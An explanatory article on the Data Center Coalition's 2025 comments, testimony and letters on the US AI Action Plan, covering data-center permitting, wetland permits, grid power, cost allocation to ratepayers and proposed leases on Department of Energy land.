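# The Data Center Coalition's comments on the 2025 US AI Action Plan and data-center permitting orders

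## The coalition, the government's 2025 request for comments, and the permits at issue

The Data Center Coalition (DCC) is the trade association of the US data center industry. In the spring of 2025, it told the federal government what its members wanted in order to build faster. It submitted a comment on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan in March, testified to a House subcommittee in April, and wrote to the Department of Energy in May. Many of its requests concerned electricity, land and permits. On July 23, 2025, the administration published the plan, a non-binding list of policy recommendations, and President Trump signed an executive order on federal permits for data centers.

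A data center is a building that houses computers for storing, processing and sending data. The computers and the machinery that cools them draw power around the clock. According to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the Department of Energy estimated that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity. The department projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. The wide range reflects how uncertain the forecasts are, but even the low end would probably require new power plants.

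### Who the coalition represents

DCC's members own or operate data centers, or rent large amounts of space in them. Its president, Josh Levi, came from a technology trade group in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. He began leading the coalition in 2019, and Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports that he still led it in November 2026. Cy McNeill directs its federal affairs. McNeill previously handled federal regulation for the utility Alliant Energy and worked at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, according to the Data Center Coalition's *Cy McNeill* staff page.

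*Written Testimony of Josh Levi* (Levi, 2025) includes an appendix on members' investments that lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alongside less familiar companies, such as Equinix, QTS and Vantage, that run data centers for other firms. Larger companies qualify for higher tiers under the terms in the Data Center Coalition's *Membership Opportunities*. The top three tiers are open only to companies with at least 150 megawatts of US capacity across several markets. A company with one working site and a 75-megawatt project under way can join a lower tier, and a large user needs 50 megawatts across two or more markets. Developers that have yet to open a site can join an associate tier. Companies that mainly mine cryptocurrency or trade in land rights cannot join, and utilities cannot sit even on the coalition's advisory council.

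These companies do not all want the same things, since a firm that builds for its own use has different concerns from a landlord with hundreds of small tenants. In a footnote to its May letter, *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Data Center Coalition (DCC) cautioned that its testimony and comments do not necessarily reflect the views of each member. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent the White House their own comments on the Action Plan, so a DCC request is not reliable evidence of what any one of them wanted.

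### The request for comments

The Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main order on AI. Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should include.

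The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) came out on February 6 and set a deadline of March 15. OSTP wanted concrete policy actions, in no more than 15 pages, with one response per person or institution. It suggested about twenty topics, among them chips, data centers, energy use, copyright and other intellectual property, export controls and safety standards. Everyone who responded also had to include a statement letting the government reuse the text in the plan without attribution. Influence is therefore hard to trace, since the plan doesn't identify the source of a passage that resembles a comment, and several commenters may have proposed the same thing.

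On April 24 the government published 10,068 responses. Officials had first removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page from NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses.

Most responses came from people with no connection to data centers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the responses and extract their recommendations. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals. Around 95% of those were about AI and copyright, often the effects on artists, and more than 90% were very short and negative and proposed no policy. The other 755 responses came from organizations, a count that IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance,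 also reached in its own analysis.

IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations and tagged 1,129 of them, nearly a quarter, as concerning infrastructure. Recurring proposals included leasing federal land for data centers, narrowing environmental review and speeding up connections to the power grid. Industry associations leaned toward infrastructure and deregulation more than other organizations did. DCC was therefore one of many commenters making infrastructure proposals.

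Organizations disagreed among themselves too. For the Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and ran the full set through a language model. They found that technology companies stressed innovation, competition with other countries and federal rules that would override state ones, while civil society groups stressed fairness, accountability and civil liberties. The close reading is the better guide here because, for the full count, the researchers told the model to place every trade association in "civil society", whatever its industry. A lobby for data center owners is therefore grouped with civil rights organizations and individual artists.

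### Which approvals a data center needs

There is no single federal permit for building a data center. A privately funded project on private land that has no wetlands and gets its power from the local utility may need few or no federal approvals. Local governments decide whether zoning allows the project, and state and local bodies handle most other matters, including building permits, roads and the siting of most power plants. States can also set terms for electricity use. In 2025, Texas legislators required data centers to take part in programs that reduce demand and to accept being disconnected first in a shortage.

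Federal law comes in through particular features of a site or its power supply. The Congressional Research Service went through the main cases:

| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404 permit | Army Corps of Engineers, or the state for some waters in Michigan and New Jersey | The builder puts dredged or fill material into federally protected waters or wetlands |
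| Lease or right of way | The agency that manages the land | Part of the project stands on federal land or crosses it |
| Nuclear license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The power comes from a new, expanded or restarted reactor |
| Hydropower license | FERC | A private company builds or expands a hydropower plant |
| Pipeline certificate | FERC | A new interstate pipeline brings gas to the power plant |
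| Clean Air Act permits | Usually a state or local agency | On-site turbines or backup generators could emit more than set amounts |

Of the permits at issue, a typical project is most likely to need an air permit, and states issue nearly all air permits. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its regulators listed 184 existing air-emissions construction permits associated with them. The great majority covered backup diesel engines.

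### How NEPA works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they approve, fund or carry it out, but it is not itself a permit. A data center of any size needs NEPA review only if it involves a federal decision. Compute Law Blog's *Federal environmental review and wetlands for AI data center sites* lists the usual triggers as a federal permit, the use of federal land, or a large enough amount of federal money.

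Once a trigger exists, the agency first checks whether the action fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already found to be normally harmless, such as routine maintenance. If the action fits, and nothing unusual about the site suggests it would cause harm, the agency can go ahead without a detailed study.

If no exclusion applies and the agency expects no significant effects, or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether significant effects are likely. If they are not, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends. The Bureau of Land Management took this route with a geothermal project in Utah that Fervo Energy is developing to supply Google. Fervo needed the bureau's approval to drill on federal land, and the bureau issued its finding in October 2024.

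An agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement if a proposal would have significant effects. It compares the proposal with alternatives, publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version before it decides. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2023, an agency should finish an assessment within one year and an impact statement within two, though it can extend both deadlines. NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. Opponents can sue over a poor study, and a lawsuit can delay a project well after the study is complete.

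### How Section 404 works

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit to put dredged or fill material into "waters of the United States," unless an exemption applies. Developers may therefore need a permit to level a wetland for a foundation or run a road across a stream. In 2023 the Supreme Court limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water, so the permit requirement no longer covers many wet areas on building sites.

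Where the law does apply, a developer can get permission in two ways. The first is an individual permit, which covers one project. The Corps publishes a notice, takes comments, and considers whether a practicable alternative would do less damage to the water. It also carries out a NEPA review, and the state must certify that the discharge will meet water quality standards. In Rogin and Corkery's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*, a PBS interview from August 2025, the Wired reporter Molly Taft said the process can be expensive and add a couple of years to a project.

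A nationwide permit is a standing approval for a whole category of activity. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers may issue one only for activities whose adverse effects are minimal, both individually and combined, and for no more than five years (*Nationwide Permit Reissuance*, 2021). The Corps does the NEPA review when it issues the permit, so builders who stay within the permit's limits do not wait for a new review. Some nationwide permits let builders start without notifying the Corps, while others require notice before work begins, called a pre-construction notification. The Corps has 45 days to respond to most of these notifications, according to an earlier round of the rules (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2016). If it does not respond in that time, the builder can generally proceed, though there are exceptions, such as when endangered species may be present.

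The permit that best fit data centers in 2025 was Nationwide Permit 39, for commercial and institutional buildings. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers listed stores, industrial facilities, restaurants, business parks and shopping centers as examples of commercial developments, but did not mention data centers. Since these were only examples, a data center could arguably still qualify. The size limit was a greater constraint, because a project could not cause the loss of more than half an acre of non-tidal waters, including wetlands. The permit also required a pre-construction notification.

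Suppose two companies plan identical data centers on private land, with private money and power from the local utility. Each site contains a federally protected, non-tidal wetland. The first company would fill 0.4 acre, which is under the half-acre limit for Nationwide Permit 39. It notifies the Corps and, if nothing goes wrong, can begin in about 45 days, though the Corps will probably make it restore or pay for wetland elsewhere. The second company would fill 2 acres, so it needs an individual permit, which requires public notice, a search for alternatives and a separate NEPA review. It could avoid this longer process by redesigning the site to spare 1.5 acres of wetland, and the limit exists partly to encourage such changes.

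Large campuses can far exceed the half-acre limit. Taft said an Amazon project in Indiana would fill almost 10 acres of wetland. She also noted that some data centers have a footprint closer to a Walmart's, and for those, wetlands may be a minor issue.

### Why the power takes longer than the building

A data center occupies one site, usually under one local government, and a developer can reuse an earlier design. Supplying its power takes more steps, many of which must happen in order. Before a new power plant can connect to the transmission grid, the grid operator must carry out an interconnection study, which identifies reliability risks and the grid equipment that must be added or replaced. Construction of the plant usually cannot start until the study is done. The plant also needs its own state approvals, and perhaps a gas pipeline with a separate permit. A transmission line is harder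 still, because it crosses many properties and sometimes several states, and each state can refuse its part of the route. FERC has a backup power to approve some interstate lines, but only in areas that the Department of Energy has designated, and the department had not finalized any as of December 2025.

Data centers also need interconnection. A site that needs several hundred megawatts typically connects directly to the transmission system, whose operator studies the effect of the new demand. Smaller sites usually connect to local distribution lines, and the utility does the study. The federal government had set no standard process for these large customers by the end of 2025, so wait times varied considerably by location. In eastern Pennsylvania, the utility PPL had more than 13 gigawatts of data center projects in advanced planning. It estimated that if all of them opened, its territory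 would be 6 gigawatts short of generation within five to six years. Some developers have responded by installing generators on their own sites, which they say is faster because it avoids some of the regulatory steps required for utility-owned plants.

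## March and April 2025: what the coalition asked for on power, equipment and wetland permits

The Data Center Coalition answered OSTP's request in March with more than 30 recommendations for federal agencies and Congress. Levi summarized them a week later in the coalition's *AI Action Plan Press Release*. He said the aim was to remove barriers to building and running data centers faster, and he named power, supply chains and workforce as areas for action. He raised all three again before Congress in April. He omitted the comment's narrower request about wetlands from his April list, perhaps because the Army Corps of Engineers can act on it without new legislation.

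### A nationwide permit for data centers

In its comment, which Molly Taft quoted in Wired, DCC asked for a nationwide permit for data centers with "robust notification and coverage thresholds." It compared its proposal with existing nationwide permits that have higher limits or require no notification.

A coverage threshold is the largest loss of protected water or wetland that a permit allows. A notification threshold is the loss above which a builder must tell the Corps before starting work. Nationwide Permit 39 covered losses of up to half an acre and required notice for every project. The permits that DCC chose for comparison suggest that by "robust" it meant looser limits.

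In the earlier example, one company fills 0.4 acre of wetland and the other fills 2 acres. If a new permit covered losses of up to 3 acres and required notice only above half an acre (both figures are invented), the first company could start right away instead of waiting about 45 days. The second could send a notice instead of getting an individual permit, so it would have much less reason to redesign its site to spare 1.5 acres of wetland. For large projects, the coverage threshold matters far more than the notice requirement.

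EPA's *Proposed 2026 NWP Summary Chart* (2025) lists a permit for scientific measuring devices and another for survey work among those that need no notice. Survey work can affect no more than a tenth of an acre, and both permits are weak precedents for a large building.

Meta, one of DCC's biggest members, separately asked for much the same thing, Taft told Rogin and Corkery on PBS. Taft said the industry argues that it needs to build quickly to compete with China, and that many data centers disturb less ground than other projects that go through the full process.

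The main drawback of a looser permit would be less scrutiny. The public cannot comment on individual projects that use a nationwide permit, according to *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026). *The 'Time-Consuming' Permits Dozens Of Data Centers Are Skipping* (Willson, 2026) describes a woman who was one of hundreds to sign a petition against a data center near her home. Without her knowledge, the government had already issued the only federal permit the project needed, and residents had no chance to comment.

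Eight Democratic senators set out the legal objection in a September 2025 letter to the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025). They were responding to the July permitting order and the Action Plan, but their argument applies equally to DCC's request. They argued that the Corps uses notice to check that a project's effects are small enough for the law to allow a nationwide permit. They doubted that large data centers could qualify, since companies had announced sites of more than 1,000 or even 2,000 acres.

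The size of a site is poor evidence of wetland damage, however. A 1,000-acre campus on dry farmland might need no Section 404 permit, while a small building could fill a valuable marsh. The senators' stronger argument was that effects vary widely with location, which is a reason to keep some check on individual projects. They also pointed out that notice helps protect endangered species. The Corps says federal rules require private builders to send a notice whenever their work might affect a listed species, so that duty would probably remain even if a new permit dropped notice for other projects.

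### Why Levi put power first

On April 1, 2025, Levi testified before the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs. In his written testimony, he called timely access to reliable energy the industry's greatest challenge. He cited a McKinsey forecast that US data center demand would rise from 25 gigawatts in 2024 to 80 gigawatts in 2030, growth of about 21% a year.

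McKinsey's figures measure the power needed for the servers that data centers can house, so they are not directly comparable with the Department of Energy's annual totals. But the department's 2028 projection implies an average draw of about 37 to 66 gigawatts, so McKinsey's 80 gigawatts for 2030 is high but not an outlier.

Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, the witness invited by the Democrats, thought Congress should be wary of such forecasts. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing transcript, *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), he recalled that analysts in the early 2000s expected the internet to send electricity demand soaring. Demand then stayed flat for two decades. Levi himself cited research that gives this some support, showing that data centers' computing output rose nearly sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use rose just 6%.

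Mark Mills, who runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, argued instead that efficiency makes computing cheaper, so people use more of it, and that demand will outrun the savings for quite a long time. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a former utility regulator from North Dakota, said that PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, expected its peak demand to rise from 150 to 185 gigawatts in five years.

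Levi attributed the shortage to timing. He told the subcommittee that a company can take a data center from groundbreaking to opening in 18 months to two years, while permitting takes an average of five years for energy projects and up to seven for transmission. On those figures, a developer that started a building and applied for its new power supply on the same day could have an idle building for three years or more. A data center that can draw on existing capacity would not have to wait for a new plant. Levi did not give a source for the permitting times at the hearing, but they explain why a data-center trade group spent so much of its testimony on power plants and transmission lines.

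### Lines, plants and permits

Several of Levi's requests were meant to shorten that wait. He asked for "robust transmission planning," which would let grid operators identify and start needed lines before shortages delay customers. He also wanted simpler permitting for interstate lines, which are held up because they need approval in one state after another.

Faster approval for a line also gives people along its route less time to object. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said his Northern Virginia district had more than 200 data centers and another 100 planned, and that residents were fighting proposed lines across several counties. He called his community a cautionary tale and wanted a national plan for placing data centers that would consider bills, the environment and security, which is much broader planning than Levi had proposed.

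The request for faster interconnection concerned the studies required before a power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, offered Texas as a model. The state added 25 gigawatts of generation from 2021 to 2023 under an approach called "connect and manage." A new plant can connect once the nearby equipment is ready, without waiting for upgrades across the wider grid, and the grid operator limits its output when lines are full. The owner can start earlier but risks not always being able to sell all the plant's power.

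Levi also asked for "innovative commercial arrangements" without defining them. The term could cover co-location, in which a data center sits beside a power plant and takes electricity from it. The Data Center Coalition filed comments in 2025 in a FERC proceeding on co-location in PJM. Co-location can reduce the need for new long-distance lines and some of the wait for them. It also raises a question about cost, because the data center may still rely on the grid when the plant shuts down. The term could also cover a long-term purchase agreement that gives a power company enough certainty to build or reopen a plant. Members of the subcommittee discussed Microsoft's deal with Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

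Levi asked for NEPA reform to be expanded to address delays in federal environmental studies. Chilson said two out of three environmental impact statements took longer than the two years the law allows. Most of the benefit to data centers would be indirect, since a power line across federal land is much more likely to need such a study than a building on private land.

Levi asked Congress to shorten lawsuits over these studies by preventing "protracted timelines in judicial review." Chilson argued more bluntly that the process gives a veto to people who may have no environmental concerns at all. Slocum answered that "permitting reform" in practice means trampling on communities' rights. They disagreed about the purpose of the lawsuits. A shorter deadline would do little harm if most suits are meant to stall projects, but it could do a lot of harm if residents use them to find and correct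 serious omissions.

Nuclear permitting was the request least likely to help by 2030. Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama thought that companies could build small reactors of a single design in two or three years and put them at closed coal and gas plants, which already have transmission lines. Mills liked the idea but said that nobody could yet buy such a reactor, and that the industry would need about a decade to develop the infrastructure to build them at scale. He expected natural gas to supply most of the new power in the meantime. Restarting an existing reactor is quicker, but Mills said this was possible at only about half a dozen plants.

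Slocum proposed reducing the need for new plants instead. Companies with data centers in several places could move computing from one to another when local power is scarce, a form of what utilities call demand response. This could bring new capacity into use sooner than any permitting change, but it suits work like training an AI model, which a company can often postpone for an hour, better than work like storing hospital records, which have to stay available.

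### Equipment, workers and financial risk

Even with a permit, a data center needs transformers, which raise or lower voltage between the power lines and the building. Levi reported waits of more than two years for some data center equipment. Manufacturers were moving production to the United States, but he did not expect results until 2026 or 2027.

He asked for a strategic transformer reserve, more domestic manufacturing and more standardized designs. Buyers could draw on the reserve when factories are behind. This could shorten the wait for an individual project, but filling the reserve would require buying transformers that are already scarce, so it might make the shortage worse at first. Standardized designs would make the reserve more useful, because a utility can only use a spare that fits its system. Slocum added that President Trump's tariffs were making the supply problem harder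 to solve, a point Levi did not address in his testimony.

Levi's workforce requests addressed shortages in construction and operations. In a 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, staffing shortages reached 48% for junior and mid-level operations jobs and 41% for electrical jobs. Shortages are worse in new markets, where local workers may lack the necessary skills. Levi asked for national technology hubs, training for veterans, and stronger programs at community colleges and historically Black colleges and universities. These measures would take time to produce electricians, and they were the least controversial items on his list.

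The value of the jobs was more disputed. Citing a PwC study, Levi said the industry directly employed more than 600,000 people in 2023 and contributed $162.7 billion in taxes. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had opened the hearing by criticizing some communities' tax breaks for data centers. He cited a billion-dollar break for Amazon in Oregon and 15 years of property tax relief for a Microsoft site in New Albany, Ohio, where the company expected to create only 30 jobs. Frost's examples and Levi's totals can both be true because much of the employment is in construction and at suppliers, often far from the town that grants the exemption.

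Levi's last request was that Congress and the administration explore programs to give utilities more certainty when they build. A utility risks building a power plant for a data center that never opens or that uses much less electricity than planned. Some utilities were protecting themselves by demanding large financial guarantees from new customers. Levi said these guarantees tied up capital for long periods and discouraged investment in some markets.

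This could speed up projects if utilities are holding back for fear of being left with the bill. But if a data center posts a smaller guarantee and its project fails, the utility's shareholders, its other customers or, under a federal program, taxpayers have to cover the loss. Slocum warned that building based on hype could leave the public paying for "stranded assets," meaning plants and lines that nobody needs.

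### Do data centers pay their full cost?

Levi told Congress that DCC's members were committed to paying their "full cost of service" for generation, transmission and distribution. He said data centers in Virginia already did so, citing a December 2024 report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's research agency.

In utility regulation, "cost of service" means that regulators add up what a utility spends to serve everyone, plus an allowed profit, and divide the total among groups of customers according to how much of the cost each group causes. A group pays its full cost if its rates cover its share, but that doesn't show what made the total grow.

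Suppose households and small businesses use 80 units of power and data centers use 20. Each unit costs $1 million a year to supply, so the utility collects $80 million from the first group and $20 million from the second. Data centers then grow to 80 units, and the 60 extra units come from new plants that cost $1.5 million each. The total bill rises to $190 million, and since both groups now use the same amount, each pays $95 million. Data centers are paying their full share, but the other customers pay $15 million more than before for the same amount of electricity.

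JLARC found that Virginia's rates at the time divided costs appropriately, as Levi said. Levi did not mention JLARC's warning that growing demand from data centers would probably raise costs for all customers. JLARC estimated that a typical residential customer of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. Subramanyam gave the subcommittee a figure in the same range, up to $23 a month ($276 a year), but within five years.

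When a utility has spare capacity, growth doesn't have to raise bills, because a new customer can help pay for existing equipment and reduce everyone else's share of the cost. But in 2025, data centers were arriving in places where utilities had to build more capacity.

Slocum went further, doubting that utilities were dividing the costs fairly at all. In his written testimony, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence & Power Needs Serve the Public Interest*, Slocum (2025) described Public Citizen as an advocacy group with more than 500,000 members and supporters. At the hearing, he relied on Harvard research into deals between utilities and technology companies. In one such paper, *Extracting Profits from the Public*, Martin and Peskoe (2025) examined how utilities that compete for data centers can offer them discounts and recover the money through other customers' rates.

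Regulators generally let utilities earn a return on what they invest in plants and lines, so a big new customer that justifies more construction can be profitable even at a discount. This evidence doesn't contradict JLARC, which studied Virginia's rates at one point in time. But it means Levi could not use that result to show what happens elsewhere, particularly where a data center's contract is confidential.

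Mills, who was much friendlier to the industry, also thought that data centers could pay more. He described technology companies as nearly indifferent to the price of power because speed mattered so much to them. He said utilities had more bargaining power than they realized and could negotiate deals that did not raise other customers' rates.

Members of Congress raised the issue with DCC directly in October 2025. The sources cited in the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (2025) concern two ways costs can spread to other customers. One is the cost of connecting a data center to the transmission system, which the Union of Concerned Scientists had analyzed in PJM. If a utility counts the new equipment as part of the general grid, all its customers help pay for it. The other is PJM's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in a future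 year. Extra demand can raise the auction price of capacity for everyone, so a data center could increase other customers' bills even if it paid its own in full.

By early 2026, politicians from both parties were treating full payment by data centers as a requirement. In January, the governors of all 13 states in the PJM region joined the White House's National Energy Dominance Council in declaring that data centers must pay for their own power infrastructure, according to *Keys To Federal Carbon Compliance In Data Center Siting* (Colwell and Dann, 2026). On March 4, President Trump established the Ratepayer Protection Pledge by proclamation, covering seven leading cloud and AI companies, according to *The Future of Data Center Power* (National Law Review, 2026).

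The pledge covered only part of the industry. The Data Center Coalition told Pennsylvania regulators in a filing that it represented 38 data center owners and operators, so most of its members cannot have been among the seven. The pledge also does not set electricity rates. State regulators approve most rates, and they still have to decide which new power lines and plants data centers should pay for.

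Republicans and Democrats at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in April 2026 agreed that data centers should pay their fair share and not shift costs onto families, according to *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), a memo by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. They disagreed about whether the states could handle the problem alone.

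## May 2025: the terms it wanted for building on federal land

Many of DCC's requests in March and April depended on Congress, the states or the utilities, but the Department of Energy had its own land to offer. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), published in the Federal Register on April 7, listed 16 sites that might suit AI data centers. They included national laboratories, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, and two former uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The department wanted construction to start at selected sites by the end of 2025 and the data centers to be operating by the end of 2027.

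Some of these sites already had transmission lines and years of survey work. The department planned to grant an easement, which is a right to use land for a particular purpose, or a ground lease, under which a company puts up its own buildings on rented land. Developers might have to pay for everything, including grid upgrades, and would still have to follow state and local rules on electricity. A company using a federal site could therefore avoid searching for land but might still have to wait for power.

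DCC replied on May 7, the last day for comments, in a letter from McNeill. The letter dates the department's request to March 7, apparently by mistake.

### Leases, contamination and tenants

The Data Center Coalition asked the department to "strongly consider" 99-year leases. If the law did not allow them, it wanted easy renewals without competition. It said this would give developers stability and security. A company on a ground lease can lose the use of its building when the lease ends. The coalition also said data centers replace their computers every three to five years. A company in year 18 of a 20-year lease would hesitate to buy new computers unless it was sure of a renewal, and its lenders would have the same worry.

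The drawback for the government is that nobody can predict what it will need the land for in 2100 or what the land will be worth. If it renewed leases without competition, it also wouldn't find out whether another company would pay more.

DCC wanted the department to disclose any known or suspected contamination and its cleanup plans. It also asked whether the department would restrict tenants, for example by country of origin. The answer matters most to landlords, who may not know who their tenants will be when they sign a lease with the department.

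Another question concerned FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services to handle government data. DCC said authorization takes 12 to 18 months on average. If the department required authorization, members without it could miss a program that was supposed to start construction within eight months. DCC asked for clear security requirements and a faster process.

### A shorter environmental review

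Because each lease would be a federal decision, NEPA would apply to every project. DCC said a categorical exclusion from detailed study would speed up construction the most, by as much as three years.

It did not give a source for that figure. The legal deadlines add up to three years only if an agency spends a full year on an environmental assessment and then another two on an impact statement. If a project needed only the assessment and the agency met its deadline, an exclusion would save at most a year.

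An exclusion could also be hard to defend. The department would have to find that building data centers normally does no significant harm, and unusual conditions at a site could still rule the exclusion out. Such conditions might include wetlands, protected species, polluted groundwater and archaeological remains, all of which DCC asked for information about at the sites.

As an alternative, DCC suggested a programmatic review, a broad study in which the department could examine issues common to several sites, such as cooling systems and backup generators, once and then look separately at each site's water and wildlife. This would probably save less time than an exclusion, but it would keep some check on individual projects. DCC also suggested adopting earlier studies of the sites and setting strict deadlines for agencies that the department has to consult.

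DCC wanted permitting agencies to have enough money and staff for every type of review, and it suggested restoring environmental agency budgets that had been cut. Opponents of faster permitting could easily support this request. An understaffed agency may take longer over a study or do it badly, and a bad study is easier to challenge in court.

### Build times and voluntary cuts in demand

DCC repeated Levi's estimate that a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. Citing McKinsey, it said power infrastructure typically takes three to five years and transmission seven to ten. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Levi's average of five years for energy permits alone.

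Counting from May 2025, a new power plant would be ready between 2028 and 2030, and a new transmission line between 2032 and 2035. The department's 2027 target was therefore realistic only where the existing grid had spare capacity. DCC said developers would ideally get electricity in about two years. It asked the department to collect studies of how much more power the existing equipment could carry, and to find out whether utilities had prepared low, medium and high forecasts of demand. Comparable forecasts would also make it easier to spot the kind of hype Slocum had warned Congress about.

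The department asked whether data centers could operate flexibly in return for a faster connection. DCC supported exploring this only through voluntary programs that reward customers for taking part. It said data centers need to be available 99.999% of the time to meet their contracts and support essential services. That allows about five minutes of outage a year.

However, a data center can draw less from the grid without shutting down its computers by switching to batteries or generators. DCC acknowledged that backup generation was relevant but said air permits and commitments to buy energy complicated matters. An air permit may limit how long diesel generators can run, for example. The uptime requirement is a strong argument against cutting off a data center that has no backup, but a weaker one against requiring a data center with adequate backup to use less grid power for a few hours,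 as Texas legislators decided to do that year.

### The electricity contract DCC preferred

The department also asked which terms in a large-load tariff, a utility's special prices and contract terms for very large users, would make an area more attractive to developers. DCC's answer was more detailed than anything Levi had told Congress about who should pay for new power:

- The terms should apply to every customer above a certain size, not just to data centers.
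- Customers should pay for at least 70% to 80% of the demand they contract for, even if they use less.
- They should have a reasonable period, often up to four years, to build up to their full demand.
- Contracts should last eight to twelve years, with an option to leave early.
- Exit fees should depend on how much the utility has invested to serve the customer, who should be able to transfer unused capacity to someone else.
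- Customers with investment-grade credit ratings should not have to post collateral, meaning money or a guarantee that the utility can claim if they fail to pay.

Suppose a data center signs a contract for 300 megawatts with a 75% minimum, and the utility charges a hypothetical $10,000 a month for each megawatt of demand. The utility builds enough equipment for all 300 megawatts and expects $3 million a month, but the data center uses only 150 megawatts.

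Without a minimum, it would pay $1.5 million a month. With one, it pays for 225 megawatts, or $2.25 million, so it spends $750,000 a month on capacity it doesn't use. The utility still receives $750,000 a month less than it expected, or $9 million a year. Unless someone else can use the spare capacity, regulators would decide how much of that shortfall falls on the utility's shareholders and how much on other customers.

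The same 150 megawatts might cost the data center nothing extra during the buildup period. If the contract called for 75 megawatts in the first year, 150 in the second, 225 in the third and 300 in the fourth, and the minimum rose with those amounts, a data center using 150 megawatts in the second year would be on schedule.

Other clauses divide other risks:

| What goes wrong | What the data center pays | What the utility or its other customers may have to cover |
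|---|---|---|
| It uses 150 of its 300 megawatts | Charges on 225 megawatts | The fixed cost of the remaining 75 |
| It leaves early | An exit fee based on the utility's added investment | Any shared costs that the fee leaves out |
| It leaves when a ten-year contract ends | Nothing more | Any unpaid cost of equipment built to last longer |
| It goes bankrupt without having posted collateral | Whatever the utility can recover as a creditor | The rest |

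DCC argued that these terms would encourage customers to forecast their needs accurately and would keep rates stable. A minimum below 100% lets a data center become somewhat more efficient without paying for power it no longer uses. The right to transfer capacity could help everyone, since another company in the queue could use that capacity instead of waiting for new equipment.

The exemption from collateral is riskier. An investment-grade company is unlikely to default soon, but its rating can fall during a twelve-year contract. DCC also wanted to exempt companies that showed "commercial viability" in some other way, but it did not define what would count. It wanted utilities to show that a customer's payments would comfortably exceed the added cost of transmission, but it did not propose the same test for the cost of new power plants.

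### Objections from public-lands and environmental groups

A week before the deadline, critics of the department's plan set out their own terms in the Next 100 Coalition's *Coalition Sounds Alarm* (2025). Eight other groups, including the League of Conservation Voters and WildEarth Guardians, signed the letter to the department from Next 100, a national network concerned with public lands. The signers wanted a longer comment period, direct talks with the communities most affected, and no fast-tracked development before a full environmental review.

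They worried that households would subsidize data centers through their electricity bills, and that some facilities would use several million gallons of water a day. They also objected to possible gas plants or small reactors in places that were already polluted. Many of the sites were near Tribal nations, waterways or wildlife habitat, yet the department had not committed to formal consultation at this stage. Next 100 acknowledged that the department was only gathering information and that NEPA would apply to any later project.

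DCC did not mention these objections in its letter. The closest it came to answering the one about bills was to say that utilities should base their terms on actual costs. It said that its members had a "vested interest" in minimizing environmental harm. It also asked for data on water and other resources before companies chose a site, but did not say how much water its members would use.

DCC also asked for records of past consultations with Tribes. Those records could help a developer avoid a sacred site, but they do not replace asking a Tribe about the new project. DCC did not answer the department's questions about working with Tribes and local communities, though respondents could skip any question.

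The two coalitions disagreed most directly about environmental review. Next 100 wanted a full study before any accelerated work, while DCC's first choice was no detailed study.

Some local opinion was hostile, but the Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments near the department's sites, supported the plan and wanted it to cover more sites. It asked the department to lease land to local development bodies, which would prepare it and sublease it to companies. This would give communities more control than if the department dealt directly with developers.

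### Four sites and much shorter leases

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the permitting order, which also promoted building on federal land. The next day, the department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It hoped to select partners by the end of the year.

The Department of Energy proposed lease terms for Idaho National Laboratory in September, before it did so for Oak Ridge. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the proposed Idaho terms as 6 to 18 months for development, one to two years for construction and at least ten years for operation, with renewals considered only after a formal review. For Oak Ridge, the department proposed 20 to 30 years with renewal options, according to the contract-listing site Sweetspot. Both proposals were far shorter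 than the 99 years DCC had wanted.

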